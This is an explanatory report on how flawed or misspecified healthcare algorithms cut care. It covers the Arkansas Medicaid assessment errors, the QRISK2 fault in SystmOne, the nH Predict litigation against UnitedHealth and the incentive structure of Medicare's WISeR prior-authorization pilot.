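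Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had her hours of care cut from 56 a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy, had the same cut. Ethel Jacobs, aged 90, had advanced dementia, was confined to bed and used a feeding tube. Legal Aid of Arkansas (2016), whose lawyers represented her, reported that her hours fell from 46 to 35 and that 47% of participants had their hours reduced. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by one of those lawyers, reports that some people lay in their own waste or developed bed sores because nobody came to turn them. State officials replied that many people had gained hours. The people suing said the state could not produce figures for either the increases or the cuts.

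Nobody at the state agency had noticed anything wrong with the software. Legal Aid sued in federal court in 2016, and its lawyer, Kevin De Liban, says the nurses could tell his clients only that the computer had decided. At the trial that October, he asked Brant Fries to assign Jacobs to a category based on her assessment report. Fries is president of InterRAI, the non-profit research group that designed the method. He found that the software had put her in too mild a category. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the state was using the wrong calculation and said it would restore her hours.

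The case exposed two errors by the software supplier, the Center for Information Management. It had used a version of the algorithm that ignored problems related to diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

The courts ruled mainly on how the state had introduced and explained the formula. In July 2016 the federal judge barred the state from cutting Jacobs's hours before trial but declined to stop it from using the assessment tool (*Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, 2016, published by Justia). In the final judgment that November, also published by Justia, Jacobs won her claims about inadequate notice but lost her claims that the state lacked ascertainable standards. The state could not reduce her hours without giving specific reasons in writing. It also promised in court to fix the notices for everyone in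 the programme.

Seven other beneficiaries sued in state court in January 2017, alleging that the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of the state Supreme Court's ruling in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them. In May 2018 the lower court found that the state had not properly announced the new method when adopting it, and barred the state from using the method for anyone until it adopted the rule correctly.

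The state could not simply go back to relying on nurses, because a federal Medicaid official quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette wrote that her agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". The state therefore reissued the same formula as an emergency rule. The lower court blocked the rule and held the state in contempt. Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) records that the Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding because the state had followed the procedure for emergency rules. By the lawyer's account, the legislature eventually told the state to get rid of the system.

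### Which of the Arkansas cuts were errors

The cerebral palsy fault was plainly a technical error, and the software company's president called it "an error on our part". The diabetes fault is harder to classify. The Markup (2020) describes both as inadvertent omissions by the company. Fries told the state that omitting diabetes had reduced care for about 19% of all beneficiaries, but he would not call it an error. New York used the same version of the algorithm, and he considered the other version only slightly better for Arkansas.

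Leaving out diabetes was a technical error because it departed from the specification, and the state's own lawyer told the court that the wrong calculation was in use. Fries may still be right that both versions are reasonable ways to measure need. If Arkansas later chose the version without diabetes on purpose, the same low hours became policy. It may have done so, because more than a year after the trial an official told Lecher he believed the state was still not counting diabetes.

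Other cuts were intended, or at least followed from the state's choices. The algorithm set only the proportions between groups, so one group might get two or three times as much care as another. The state decided how many hours that meant. If it set the hours too low, people would not get enough help even if the software had no errors. Dobbs's case suggests that this happened. Lecher, writing after the cerebral palsy fault was discovered, thought it almost certain that Dobbs's next assessment would bring another cut.

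A rough count also suggests that many of the cuts were not errors. If 47% of about 8,000 people lost hours, nearly 3,800 people were cut. The diabetes fault affected about 1,500 people and the cerebral palsy fault affected hundreds. Even if those groups did not overlap and everyone in them lost hours, more than a thousand cuts would remain unexplained by either fault. The count is approximate because the percentages come from opposing sides in a lawsuit.

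The appeals did little to reveal the faults. At one point before the federal ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, mostly Legal Aid clients who argued on procedural grounds. An overturn rate below 5% does not show that the decisions were sound, because a person cannot point out a software fault that the agency itself has not found. In internal emails that Lecher saw, state officials discussed whether people who had not appealed over the cerebral palsy error had given up their right to contest it. One official eventually wrote that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do".

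### The QRISK2 fault in British general practice

A software fault in Britain affected many more people but probably did much less harm to each. QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and general practitioners use it to help decide whom to offer preventive drugs such as statins. NICE recommends offering statins when the risk exceeds 10% and lifestyle changes have not worked or are unsuitable. Until 2014 the threshold was 20%.

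The QRISK2 equation was sound, but software from one supplier, TPP, supplied it with wrong data. TPP had built the calculator into SystmOne, its record system for general practices, which filled in the form from the patient's record. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that some clinical codes were missing from the tool before TPP integrated it. TPP then made mistakes in translating QRISK2's codes into the different set used by SystmOne. As a result, the calculator could miss a diagnosis that a doctor had recorded correctly. Doctors avoided the fault if they cleared the form and typed in the details themselves, or used the online version.

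TPP identified the problem in April 2016, but the errors could go back to 2009. The company estimated that they affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 at each of 2,600 practices. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reported that the UK medicines regulator had the tool switched off. The tool was working again by June. The regulator's statement, MHRA (2016), said that the fault had made some scores too high and others too low, and that the overall risk to patients was low.

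Most of the errors were small, so the danger was greatest near a treatment threshold. A patient whose true risk was 11% might not have been offered a statin because the software showed 9%. *In full*, Geddes's letter from NHS England to the affected practices, explains how doctors should find such patients. TPP corrected the code translations, recalculated the scores and produced lists for review. Patients who were not on statins and whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more were among the first to be checked.

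Some decisions were hard to undo. A patient who had started statins because of a score above 10% might now have a corrected score below it. But statins lower cholesterol, which lowers the score, so nobody could tell what her risk would have been without them. The letter suggested that such patients could continue taking statins or try stopping.

The fault should not have affected the oldest patients, because the guidance treats everyone over 85 as high risk without any calculation. People in their late seventies were probably also less exposed than younger patients, since age alone puts many of them well above 10%. In the life-year example, however, the 75-year-old was closer to the cut-off than the 45-year-old, and a small error was enough to deny her treatment.

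### Telling an error from a misspecified objective

To find out why a system denied someone care, an investigator needs the system's written specification. The investigator uses it to work out the result from the same inputs without the software, as Fries did for Jacobs. If this result differs from the system's, the software has a fault. The investigator then checks the inputs against the patient and her records, corrects any mistakes, and reruns the case. If the denial disappears, an error caused it; otherwise, the cause may be the objective or the policy behind it.

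In the invented example, these checks would reverse the 45-year-old's denial but not the 85-year-old's. They would detect no errors in the care-management tool that predicted spending.

The test is hardest to apply to a model that learned from data, because nobody can look up a patient's true survival gain. One death does not show that a forecast of likely survival was wrong, so the investigator has to compare predictions with outcomes across many patients.

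It also helps to change one thing at a time when measuring the effect of a software fault. The recalculated QRISK2 scores used patients' latest records, so a higher score might reflect either the corrected software or the patient's older age. Using the latest records was right for deciding on treatment, but to measure the fault, an investigator would have to run the old records through the corrected software.

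None of this works if the specification is secret. Idaho refused to disclose its formula, calling it a trade secret. Brown and colleagues report that the state had no process for checking whether the budgets met people's needs. The people who heard appeals could not understand the formula, according to the lawyer who led the case for more than 4,000 residents.

In 2025, Nebraska introduced an InterRAI tool to set funding for people with developmental disabilities. The current dispute over it involves both an alleged error and a contested policy. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reports that the tool reduced funding for nearly 600 people. The state says 717 more people have gained access to services since the change. By the end of January 2026, 238 families had appealed and none had won.

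In September, two parents who work in mental health told a state committee that officials had made typing errors when copying the InterRAI table that helps set each person's funding. They said such errors could give one person nearly $68,000 too much and deny the same amount to another who needs it (Bamer, 2026, *Mental health professionals highlight errors in Nebraska assessment for developmentally disabled*). The state says it will review the concerns but has not confirmed any errors. An investigator could settle the matter by comparing the state's table with the original and rerunning the affected cases.

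The parents' other main complaint is that the tool lowers funding for people who live with their families because it counts relatives' help as "informal support". Correcting the table would not resolve this. Nancy Enstrom, who is 74 and cares for her 51-year-old daughter at home, says state officials told her that her daughter would be in a higher funding tier if she lived elsewhere.

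## The nH Predict case: length-of-stay forecasts and older patients' coverage

nH Predict is software that forecasts how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy after a hospital stay. Its owner, naviHealth, manages post-acute care for Medicare Advantage plans and belongs to UnitedHealth Group, a large US insurer. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, and other patients later joined them. They allege that the company used the forecasts to end older people's coverage while they still needed care. UnitedHealth denies this, and no court has yet decided who is right.

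### A forecast built from other patients' stays

In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that nH Predict estimates a patient's medical needs, length of stay and target discharge date by comparing her diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million.

UnitedHealth Group describes nH Predict in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a brief opposing the plaintiffs' demands for documents. The tool estimates how long a patient will stay, how much function she will regain, how much therapy she will have, what help she will need afterwards and how likely she is to return to hospital. It also shows where similar patients went after discharge. UnitedHealth says this helps staff prepare for discharge, for example by arranging home care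 or ordering safety devices.

On either description, the forecast seems to rest on how long earlier patients stayed, which is a proxy for how long they needed to stay. Some may have left early because an insurer stopped paying, and others may have stayed on because nobody was at home to look after them. A model trained on those stays could accurately predict how long the next patient will stay and still be wrong about how long she needs to, just as the care-management tool accurately predicted spending but not illness.

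Age plays a different role here than in the life-year score. The plaintiffs list it as one of the inputs, but being older may well lengthen the predicted stay, since older people tend to recover more slowly. The people affected are old mainly because Medicare Advantage covers few people under 65.

### How a forecast becomes a limit

In an invented example, ten similar patients need 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26 days in a nursing facility. The average is 17 days, which is a sensible forecast for the next similar patient even though none of the ten needs exactly 17. If the facility uses the forecast to book a home-care nurse, it can correct a mistake with a phone call. If the insurer stops paying after day 17, five patients lose a total of 25 days of covered care. The other five leave before day 17, but their unused days don't go to the patients who need longer.

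The limit can also distort later forecasts if the developer adds the shortened stays to the database, recalculates the average and uses the new figure as the next year's limit.

| Invented example | Forecast, used as a limit | Patients cut short, of 10 | Average stay that results |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 17.0 days | 5 | 14.5 days |
| Second year | 14.5 days | 6 | 13.1 days |
| Third year | 13.1 days | 7 | 12.2 days |

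The patients in every row need 17 days on average. The hospital that retrained its model on deaths its own refusals had caused had the same problem. The table shows only what could happen, and naviHealth may well exclude or adjust for stays that ended because coverage ended.

Citing the health news outlet STAT, the plaintiffs allege that naviHealth set targets to keep stays within 1% of the projected days, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, dates the target to 2023 and attributes it to naviHealth's internal documents. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, filed on 4 September 2026, UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations about both the target and the discipline.

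Neither the complaint nor the newsletter specifies whether the target applied to each patient or to an average across patients. One percent of 17 days is about four hours, so nobody could meet the target for every patient without ignoring how each was recovering. But a company could meet it as an average over thousands of patients without cutting anyone's care short, provided the forecasts were right on average.

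An average over one employee's patients would be much harder to control. If she had ten patients drawn at random from a large group with the spread in the example, their average need would typically differ from 17 days by almost two days through chance alone, about ten times the permitted margin. She would need about 1,100 patients for their average need to fall within 1% of 17 days two times out of three. With fewer, she could meet the target reliably only by moving discharges towards the forecast.

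### Gene Lokken's nineteen days

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fell at his home in Wisconsin in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. By the plaintiffs' account, he was so weak that he entered a nursing facility as a hospice resident, but after a month he began to improve. Around 24 June, his orthopaedic doctor replaced his splint with a removable boot and allowed him to begin physical therapy.

UnitedHealth paid for his post-acute care from 1 to 20 July and then stopped. UnitedHealth said in its notice that more inpatient days were "not medically necessary" and that there was a safe plan for his discharge. According to the complaint, it rejected the family's appeal on the grounds that he had no acute medical problems, fed himself and needed little help with washing and grooming, although his therapist's notes recorded "Paralysis/Weakness". The family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month to keep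 him in the facility until he died there on 17 July 2023.

UnitedHealth Group admits the fractures, the therapy in early July and the dates of coverage. It also admits not paying for the services he received after the denial. It denies that it decided without reviewing his records, and says it lacks the knowledge to confirm much of the rest.

The complaint's account of his care doesn't say how many days nH Predict forecast for him, so readers can't tell whether his coverage ended on the predicted day or whether the forecast had anything to do with it. His long stay may show that he was far from ready to go home in July 2022, but some of it may have been long-term residential care that Medicare's nursing-facility benefit doesn't cover.

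The plaintiffs argue that the pattern across their cases points to the software. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) lists when UnitedHealth stopped paying: after about 14 days for Glennette Kell, 10 for Carol Clemens, 13 for Jackie Martin, and between 10 and 19 for each of Frank Perry's four admissions. The numbers are fairly close, but people joined the lawsuit because UnitedHealth had refused them coverage, so the list leaves out patients whose coverage lasted as long as they needed. A fixed timetable for reviewing cases could also produce similar numbers without any forecast.

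Some refusals in the complaint fit the theory less well than others. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict in prior authorization reviews in May 2023. Darlene Buckner was refused coverage six months later, while waiting to leave hospital after open-heart surgery. One of Perry's refusals was for an inpatient rehabilitation hospital, which gives more intensive therapy, and UnitedHealth says it doesn't use the tool for those. If both statements are true, other parts of the review process produced these refusals.

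### Who decides that a stay is over

UnitedHealth's main defence is that doctors make every denial. The company says about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, deal with patients and facilities. They can approve more coverage but can't deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that further care is necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. According to the company, the medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to the patient's own clinical information and don't rely on nH Predict.

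Those criteria can exclude a patient who hasn't fully recovered. Medicare pays for a nursing-facility stay only if she needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that, in practice, she can get only as an inpatient there. Someone who still can't climb stairs but could have therapy at home may not qualify.

According to the same account, however, coordinators use nH Predict to help set the date of each review. At the review, they collect records from the facility and either extend the coverage or refer the case to a doctor. UnitedHealth adds that coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgement, and that Medicare's rules require periodic assessments anyway.

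The number of reviews could matter as much as who conducts them. If each review had a 10% chance of wrongly ending a patient's coverage, four reviews would give her about a 34% chance of wrongly losing it at least once (1 − 0.9⁴). Kell says she received three notices in three weeks. The first came on 14 September 2023, two weeks after she entered a facility with her leg held rigid by a metal frame. An independent reviewer reversed it on 27 September, but UnitedHealth had sent a second notice the day before. The third came on 5 October. The plaintiffs allege that staff had instructions to issue a new denial after every successful appeal, which UnitedHealth also denies.

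Both sides could therefore be partly right. A doctor might decide every denial without seeing a forecast, while the forecast influenced which cases reached a doctor and when. The doctor's review would then be real, but an early forecast date would still make a slow-healing patient face a decision sooner than she otherwise would have.

### What the court has left to decide

On 13 February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed the claims for unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith, negligence, and unfair and deceptive insurance practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealthcare AI Lawsuit Can Proceed, Federal Judge Rules* (2025). He found that the federal Medicare Act overrides state-law claims of this kind. He let two claims proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law implies in every contract. He also excused the plaintiffs from completing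 Medicare's appeals process before suing, according to DLA Piper's *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed* (2025). That process has five stages, and the plaintiffs say that reaching the last one often takes years.

The surviving claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its coverage documents that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about members' care. The federal rule on algorithms in Medicare Advantage is a separate matter, covered in a later section.

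A verdict would therefore not settle whether the denials were medically correct. If the plaintiffs win, they will have shown that UnitedHealth let software make decisions it had promised people would make, even if some of the denials were correct. If UnitedHealth wins because doctors made the decisions, those doctors may still have ended some stays too soon.

UnitedHealth wanted to begin with documents about the named plaintiffs only. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused, and on 9 March 2026 she ordered much wider disclosure in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). UnitedHealth must hand over:

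- its policies on post-acute claims since January 2017, more than two years before it began using nH Predict
- documents on how the tool works, what its makers wanted from it, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions
- any savings on post-acute care that it projected when it bought naviHealth
- evaluations, pay and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations
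- records of its internal AI review board's oversight of the tool
- contact details for staff involved in ending coverage for 300 members.

The disciplinary records should help show whether naviHealth punished staff for departing from the forecasts. But Elkins did not require the company to produce the tool's data, rules, source code or medical guidelines, because she was not persuaded that they bear on a contract claim. Without them, the plaintiffs' experts will struggle to rerun Lokken's forecast as Brant Fries reran Ethel Jacobs's assessment in Arkansas. The public may also see little of what UnitedHealth does produce. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a law firm's summary, says discovery materials will not be publicly available.

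Elkins left open whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to decide coverage, calling that a question for later in the case. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* reports that UnitedHealth first had 21 days to produce the documents, then got until 29 April after citing the difficulty of collecting nearly nine years of records. It obtained a further extension in May. That same month, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to represent a nationwide class and set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial.

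Those dates may slip. In August UnitedHealth asked to add a filed-rate defence, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices a regulator has accepted. The defence matters here because the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance, as the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) explains. Elkins allowed it on 1 September, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). She also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps.

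### Denials before and after naviHealth

Complaints that UnitedHealth and other insurers ended coverage too early were common before the lawsuit. A vice president of the American Health Care Association, which represents nursing homes, told Fortune (2022) that a plan can typically decide how long someone stays "without laying eyes on the person". Nursing homes lose income when coverage ends, so they have their own reason to object. Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer that naviHealth served, faces a class action with nearly identical allegations. Cigna faces one over a different system, PxDx, which a later section covers.

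The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations sought documents and information from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS for *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by its Democratic majority staff. From 2019 to 2022, all three insurers denied prior authorization for post-acute care far more often than for other care, according to the American Hospital Association's summary (2024). *Refusal of Recovery* accuses the insurers of deliberately targeting these expensive stays to increase profits.

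The plaintiffs rely in particular on the rise in UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care, from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. naviHealth took over the reviews in July 2019. Elkins considered this relevant enough to order the release of older records, so that the plaintiffs could compare the company's practices before and after naviHealth took over.

The timing is consistent with the plaintiffs' case but doesn't show that the forecasts caused the increase. naviHealth brought its own staff, training, review procedures and software, and any of these could have raised the denial rate. The first year in the comparison also includes six months of naviHealth's work. In addition, the investigation examined prior authorization, which mostly determines whether patients can start post-acute care, while nH Predict's forecasts relate most directly to when that care ends.

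The most recent official figures also concern admission. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (June 2026) covers requests that 19 insurers received in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities. The insurers denied 12% of these requests overall, with rates at individual insurers ranging from 0.4% to 23%. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those they reconsidered on appeal.

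naviHealth handled half of all the requests and denied 14%. Insurers that did the work themselves denied 11%, and other contractors 9%. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, the insurers reversed 97%. The inspectors doubted whether insurers were training and supervising their contractors properly. They also found that people who already lived in nursing homes had 40% of their requests denied, compared with 11% for everyone else. An insurer might assume that a resident already gets enough nursing where she is, but the inspectors did not settle the reason and asked the federal agency that runs Medicare to investigate it. The agency neither accepted nor rejected their recommendations.

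These results are poor evidence about nH Predict. They cover one month, more than a year after UnitedHealth says naviHealth's coordinators stopped using the tool for admission reviews. If that is true, people made the denials behind the 97% reversal rate without the forecast, and removing the software would not have prevented them. Also, the lawsuit is mostly about patients whom UnitedHealth had already agreed to cover.

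### Where the "90% error rate" comes from

The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth used a model it knew to have a 90% error rate, and news reports and social media posts have repeated the number. It comes from a later paragraph of the complaint, where they allege "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but can't yet prove, that over 90% of denials are reversed through an internal appeal or a hearing. This must be a share of the denials that somebody challenged, not of all denials, because the plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered reads the figure the same way.

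Moving from that figure to an error rate requires an assumption about everyone who did not appeal. Let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal and *r* the share of those appeals that succeed. Suppose also that every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. The true share of wrong denials then lies between

*a* × *r* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*).

According to the inspector general's figures, patients appeal 18 of every 100 denials of nursing-facility admission and win about 17 of those appeals. The other 82 denials remain unexamined, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 17%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 99%, if every unappealed denial was wrong.

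The plaintiffs' own figures give an even wider range, from about 0.2% to almost 100%. Their 0.2% is also wrong for this population because it comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which mostly serve people too young for Medicare. The inspectors found an appeal rate 90 times as high for nursing-facility denials.

KFF reports the inspectors' appeal figures for two other kinds of post-acute care. Applying the same calculation to them shows how misleading an overturn rate can be on its own.

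| Type of facility | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17–99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 31% | 43% | 13–82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13–77% |

The overturn rate for nursing facilities is more than double the others, but the minimum share of denials that were wrong is only slightly higher, because a smaller share of nursing-facility denials was appealed. The appeals data fit two explanations. Hospitals and families may appeal only the clearest mistakes when a nursing facility is at stake and try weaker cases elsewhere, or insurers may refuse nursing-facility care more carelessly.

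People also disagree about who fails to appeal. A hospital case worker who knows the rules will often appeal the cases she can win, so the unappealed denials would be correct more often than the appealed ones. But a confused patient with no family nearby may not appeal however strong her case is. The share of all denials that were wrong would be 58% if half of the 82 unappealed denials were wrong, and 28% if 13% of them were.

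The 13% comes from the inspector general's 2022 study, which sampled denials at random instead of relying on appeals. The same study found mistakes in 18% of payment denials, as the American Physical Therapy Association, APTA (2022), reports. The study covered all kinds of care, so the 13% can't be used as the unknown figure for nursing facilities. But it is far below the roughly 80% of appeals that succeed across Medicare Advantage, and the gap shows why only a random sample can measure how often an insurer is wrong.

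Even the lower bound of 17% holds only if a reversal means the first decision was wrong. Some reversals may happen because the hospital sent a missing document, as KFF has noted about appeals in general. The near-total success rate is still hard to explain that way. If missing paperwork does explain most reversals, insurers are refusing patients over documents they obtain within days, while the patients wait. KFF reports that a first denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average, often while the patient was paying a daily charge for her hospital bed.

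nH Predict forecasts a number of days, so its error is the difference between the forecast and the number of days a patient turned out to need. No overturn rate measures that difference. A forecast that is accurate for the average patient could still precede a wrongful denial if someone applied it to a patient who was recovering more slowly. A doctor might also ignore a bad forecast, in which case it could do no harm.

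The appeals process is also different for stays that are ending. The patient appeals to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that reviews decisions for Medicare, whereas in the June figures the insurers were reversing their own decisions. Among the plaintiffs, Clemens lost such appeals in December 2023 and February 2024, Perry lost repeatedly, and Kell won her first appeal but lost her next. These cases are too few to establish an overturn rate for ended stays, but they give no reason to assume that it is near 97%.

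### The case for shorter stays

Those lost appeals are also the complaint's best support for UnitedHealth's side. Reviewers with no stake in the insurer's profits agreed that some patients no longer met Medicare's conditions for skilled nursing care, even though their doctors wanted them to stay. Kell's reviewer found ending her care inappropriate on 27 September 2023 but appropriate on 10 October, so the answer can change within two weeks. At least some patients therefore stay in a facility longer than Medicare covers.

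An insurer also has a legitimate reason to review how long patients stay in a facility. UnitedHealth Group points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to contain costs, and that the agency in charge of Medicare regards such reviews as a way to reduce inappropriate care. A treating doctor may recommend a few more days out of caution, and a facility that earns money for each day has little reason to object. Someone who could have had therapy at home may then sleep badly in a shared room or catch an infection, and the public money spent on the stay could have paid for another person's care.

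A forecast can help with all of this if staff use it as a prompt to prepare for discharge. If the coordinator knows that similar patients usually leave after about 17 days, she can order a stair rail on day 10. Otherwise the patient may spend a week waiting for it in a bed she no longer needs. Each of the ten patients in the earlier example would still leave when they were ready.

An appeal reviewer decides whether a patient meets the coverage criteria on that day, so winning an appeal doesn't show whether patients who leave sooner do as well as those who stay. Clemens went home on about 3 January 2024 after losing her appeal, fell three days later and, by the plaintiffs' account, suffered a brain haemorrhage three days after that. Perry fell the day after he left his facility in May 2023, but wasn't seriously injured. The plaintiffs blame the early discharges, which is plausible, but frail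 people also fall in nursing facilities, and nobody can tell from two cases how many falls a longer stay would have prevented.

In describing what nH Predict is for, UnitedHealth gives no figures on readmissions, falls or deaths among patients whose coverage ended near the forecast date, though such figures are what would support its case. Comparing these patients with those who stayed longer would not be enough, because people who stay longer are usually sicker. If some medical directors regularly end coverage earlier than others, and patients are assigned to them more or less at random, a fairer test would compare outcomes between the two groups of patients. Any difference must then come mostly from the coverage decisions. naviHealth already has most of the records such a study would need.

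## The WISeR pilot: reviewers paid from care Medicare does not fund

naviHealth belongs to the same group as the insurer whose claims it reviews, so outsiders can't easily see what either gains from a denial. In a pilot in traditional Medicare, the federal government has put the reviewer's gain in a contract. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, began on 1 January 2026 in six states and is due to run until the end of 2031. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, chose technology companies to review requests for certain treatments. It pays them a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse one.

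A company could use software that applies Medicare's rules perfectly and still earn more by refusing care those rules cover. The misspecified objective would then be in the contract, where an engineer inspecting the code would not find it.

### What the companies review

WISeR at first covered 13 kinds of service, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that has sued CMS for records about the pilot. They include epidural steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that in April CMS postponed two services, deep brain stimulation and a spinal procedure. CMS left out emergency care, inpatient-only services and treatments that would be risky to delay,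 so the pilot reviews coverage of mostly planned outpatient care rather than triaging emergencies.

Each company handles one state. Financial Express lists them as Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona.

Prior authorization is formally optional, so a doctor in one of these states can ask for approval first or treat the patient first. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes the consequences of each choice. If she asks first and the company approves, the contractor that handles Medicare's bills will generally pay. If the company refuses, the contractor denies the claim. If she treats first, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, and she risks never being paid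 for care she has already given.

The companies use AI to check a patient's documents against Medicare's existing coverage rules. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. The doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and can ask to discuss each resubmission with a clinician.

### What a denial is worth to the company

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* bases the reviewing company's payment for a refused request on Medicare's average spending on that service in that region. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. It pays once per patient for each service, and it does not pay if a resubmission or an appeal overturns the refusal.

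Sources disagree about the company's share of the savings. EFF put it at up to 20% in March 2026, while HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* gives up to 25%. CMS changed the payment terms in December 2025, according to the version history in its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), and that change might explain the difference.

Write *s* for the company's share after all adjustments, *P* for the price of the service, and *r* for the chance that a resubmission or appeal reverses the refusal. The company can then expect a refusal to bring in

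*s* × *P* × (1 − *r*).

Reviewers earn nothing for approving a treatment, and the more expensive the treatment, the more they earn for refusing it. Their payment formula leaves out the treatment's benefit, whereas the life-year score subtracted cost from benefit, so a large enough benefit could outweigh a high price.

In an invented example, the service costs $1,000 and the company's share is 20%. A correct refusal has a 2% chance of reversal, so it is worth $196 to the company on average. A wrong refusal is worth less only if someone challenges it, because 90% of those challenges succeed.

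| Wrong refusals that anyone challenges (invented example) | Chance of reversal | Expected payment for a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | $182 |
| 50% | 45% | $110 |
| 100% | 90% | $20 |

If one in ten wrong refusals is challenged, roughly the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage, being wrong costs the company an average of $14 per refusal. Even if all of them are challenged, the company earns $20 more from a wrong refusal than from the approval the patient should have had. A company that cared only about these payments would refuse every request, however accurate its software was.

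Under the payment rules, a company loses its payment for a refusal that is reversed, which mostly puts it back where an approval would have left it. A fine for each reversal could make a wrong refusal no more profitable for the company than an approval. CMS would have to charge about $22 per reversal if everyone challenged their refusals, but about $2,000 if only one in ten did.

Another CMS safeguard is that the company pays for every extra review itself, so a refusal may cost the company more than it earns if the doctor resubmits the request three times. Resubmitting is also easier than a formal appeal, so doctors may well challenge more refusals than they do in Medicare Advantage. CMS planned to collect data on each company's resubmissions and reversals, which would make it possible to measure how strong this safeguard is.

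The quality adjustment looks weaker. EFF reports that, according to CMS's data reporting guide, a low score reduces payments by only 5–10%. In the example, a company would earn $1.96 million from 10,000 correct refusals and lose $196,000 of that to a 10% cut. At the 10% challenge rate, about 1,200 wrong refusals would earn that back, and any more would increase its income. CMS can also withhold all payment or end the contract, which is a much bigger threat if its audits catch the wrong refusals.

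### CMS's reasons for paying this way

Doctors in traditional Medicare have the opposite incentive, because they earn more by treating more. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) cites an estimate that Medicare spent $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Such care can also hurt patients. CMS cites a study that linked treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse to as many as 6,700 premature deaths.

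Medicare's regular contractors have less reason than the pilot's reviewers to look for waste, because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews. GAO notes that people check fewer than 1% of claims. A supporter of the pilot could argue that reviewers with a stake in the savings would look harder, but that stake would also reward them for finding waste where there is none.

Earlier uses of prior authorization in traditional Medicare give CMS some evidence that the method is safe, but they can't show that WISeR's payment model is safe, because reviewers in those programmes didn't receive a share of the savings. An evaluation of prior authorization for routine ambulance rides found no rise in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. After CMS required approval for certain outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery and vein treatment, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million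 in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023.

Skin substitutes are the clearest example of the spending CMS wants to control, and a reviewer who stops an unnecessary one saves the public a lot of money. Financial Express, citing KFF, reports that Medicare's average payment per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. In 2024 they accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on all the services in the pilot.

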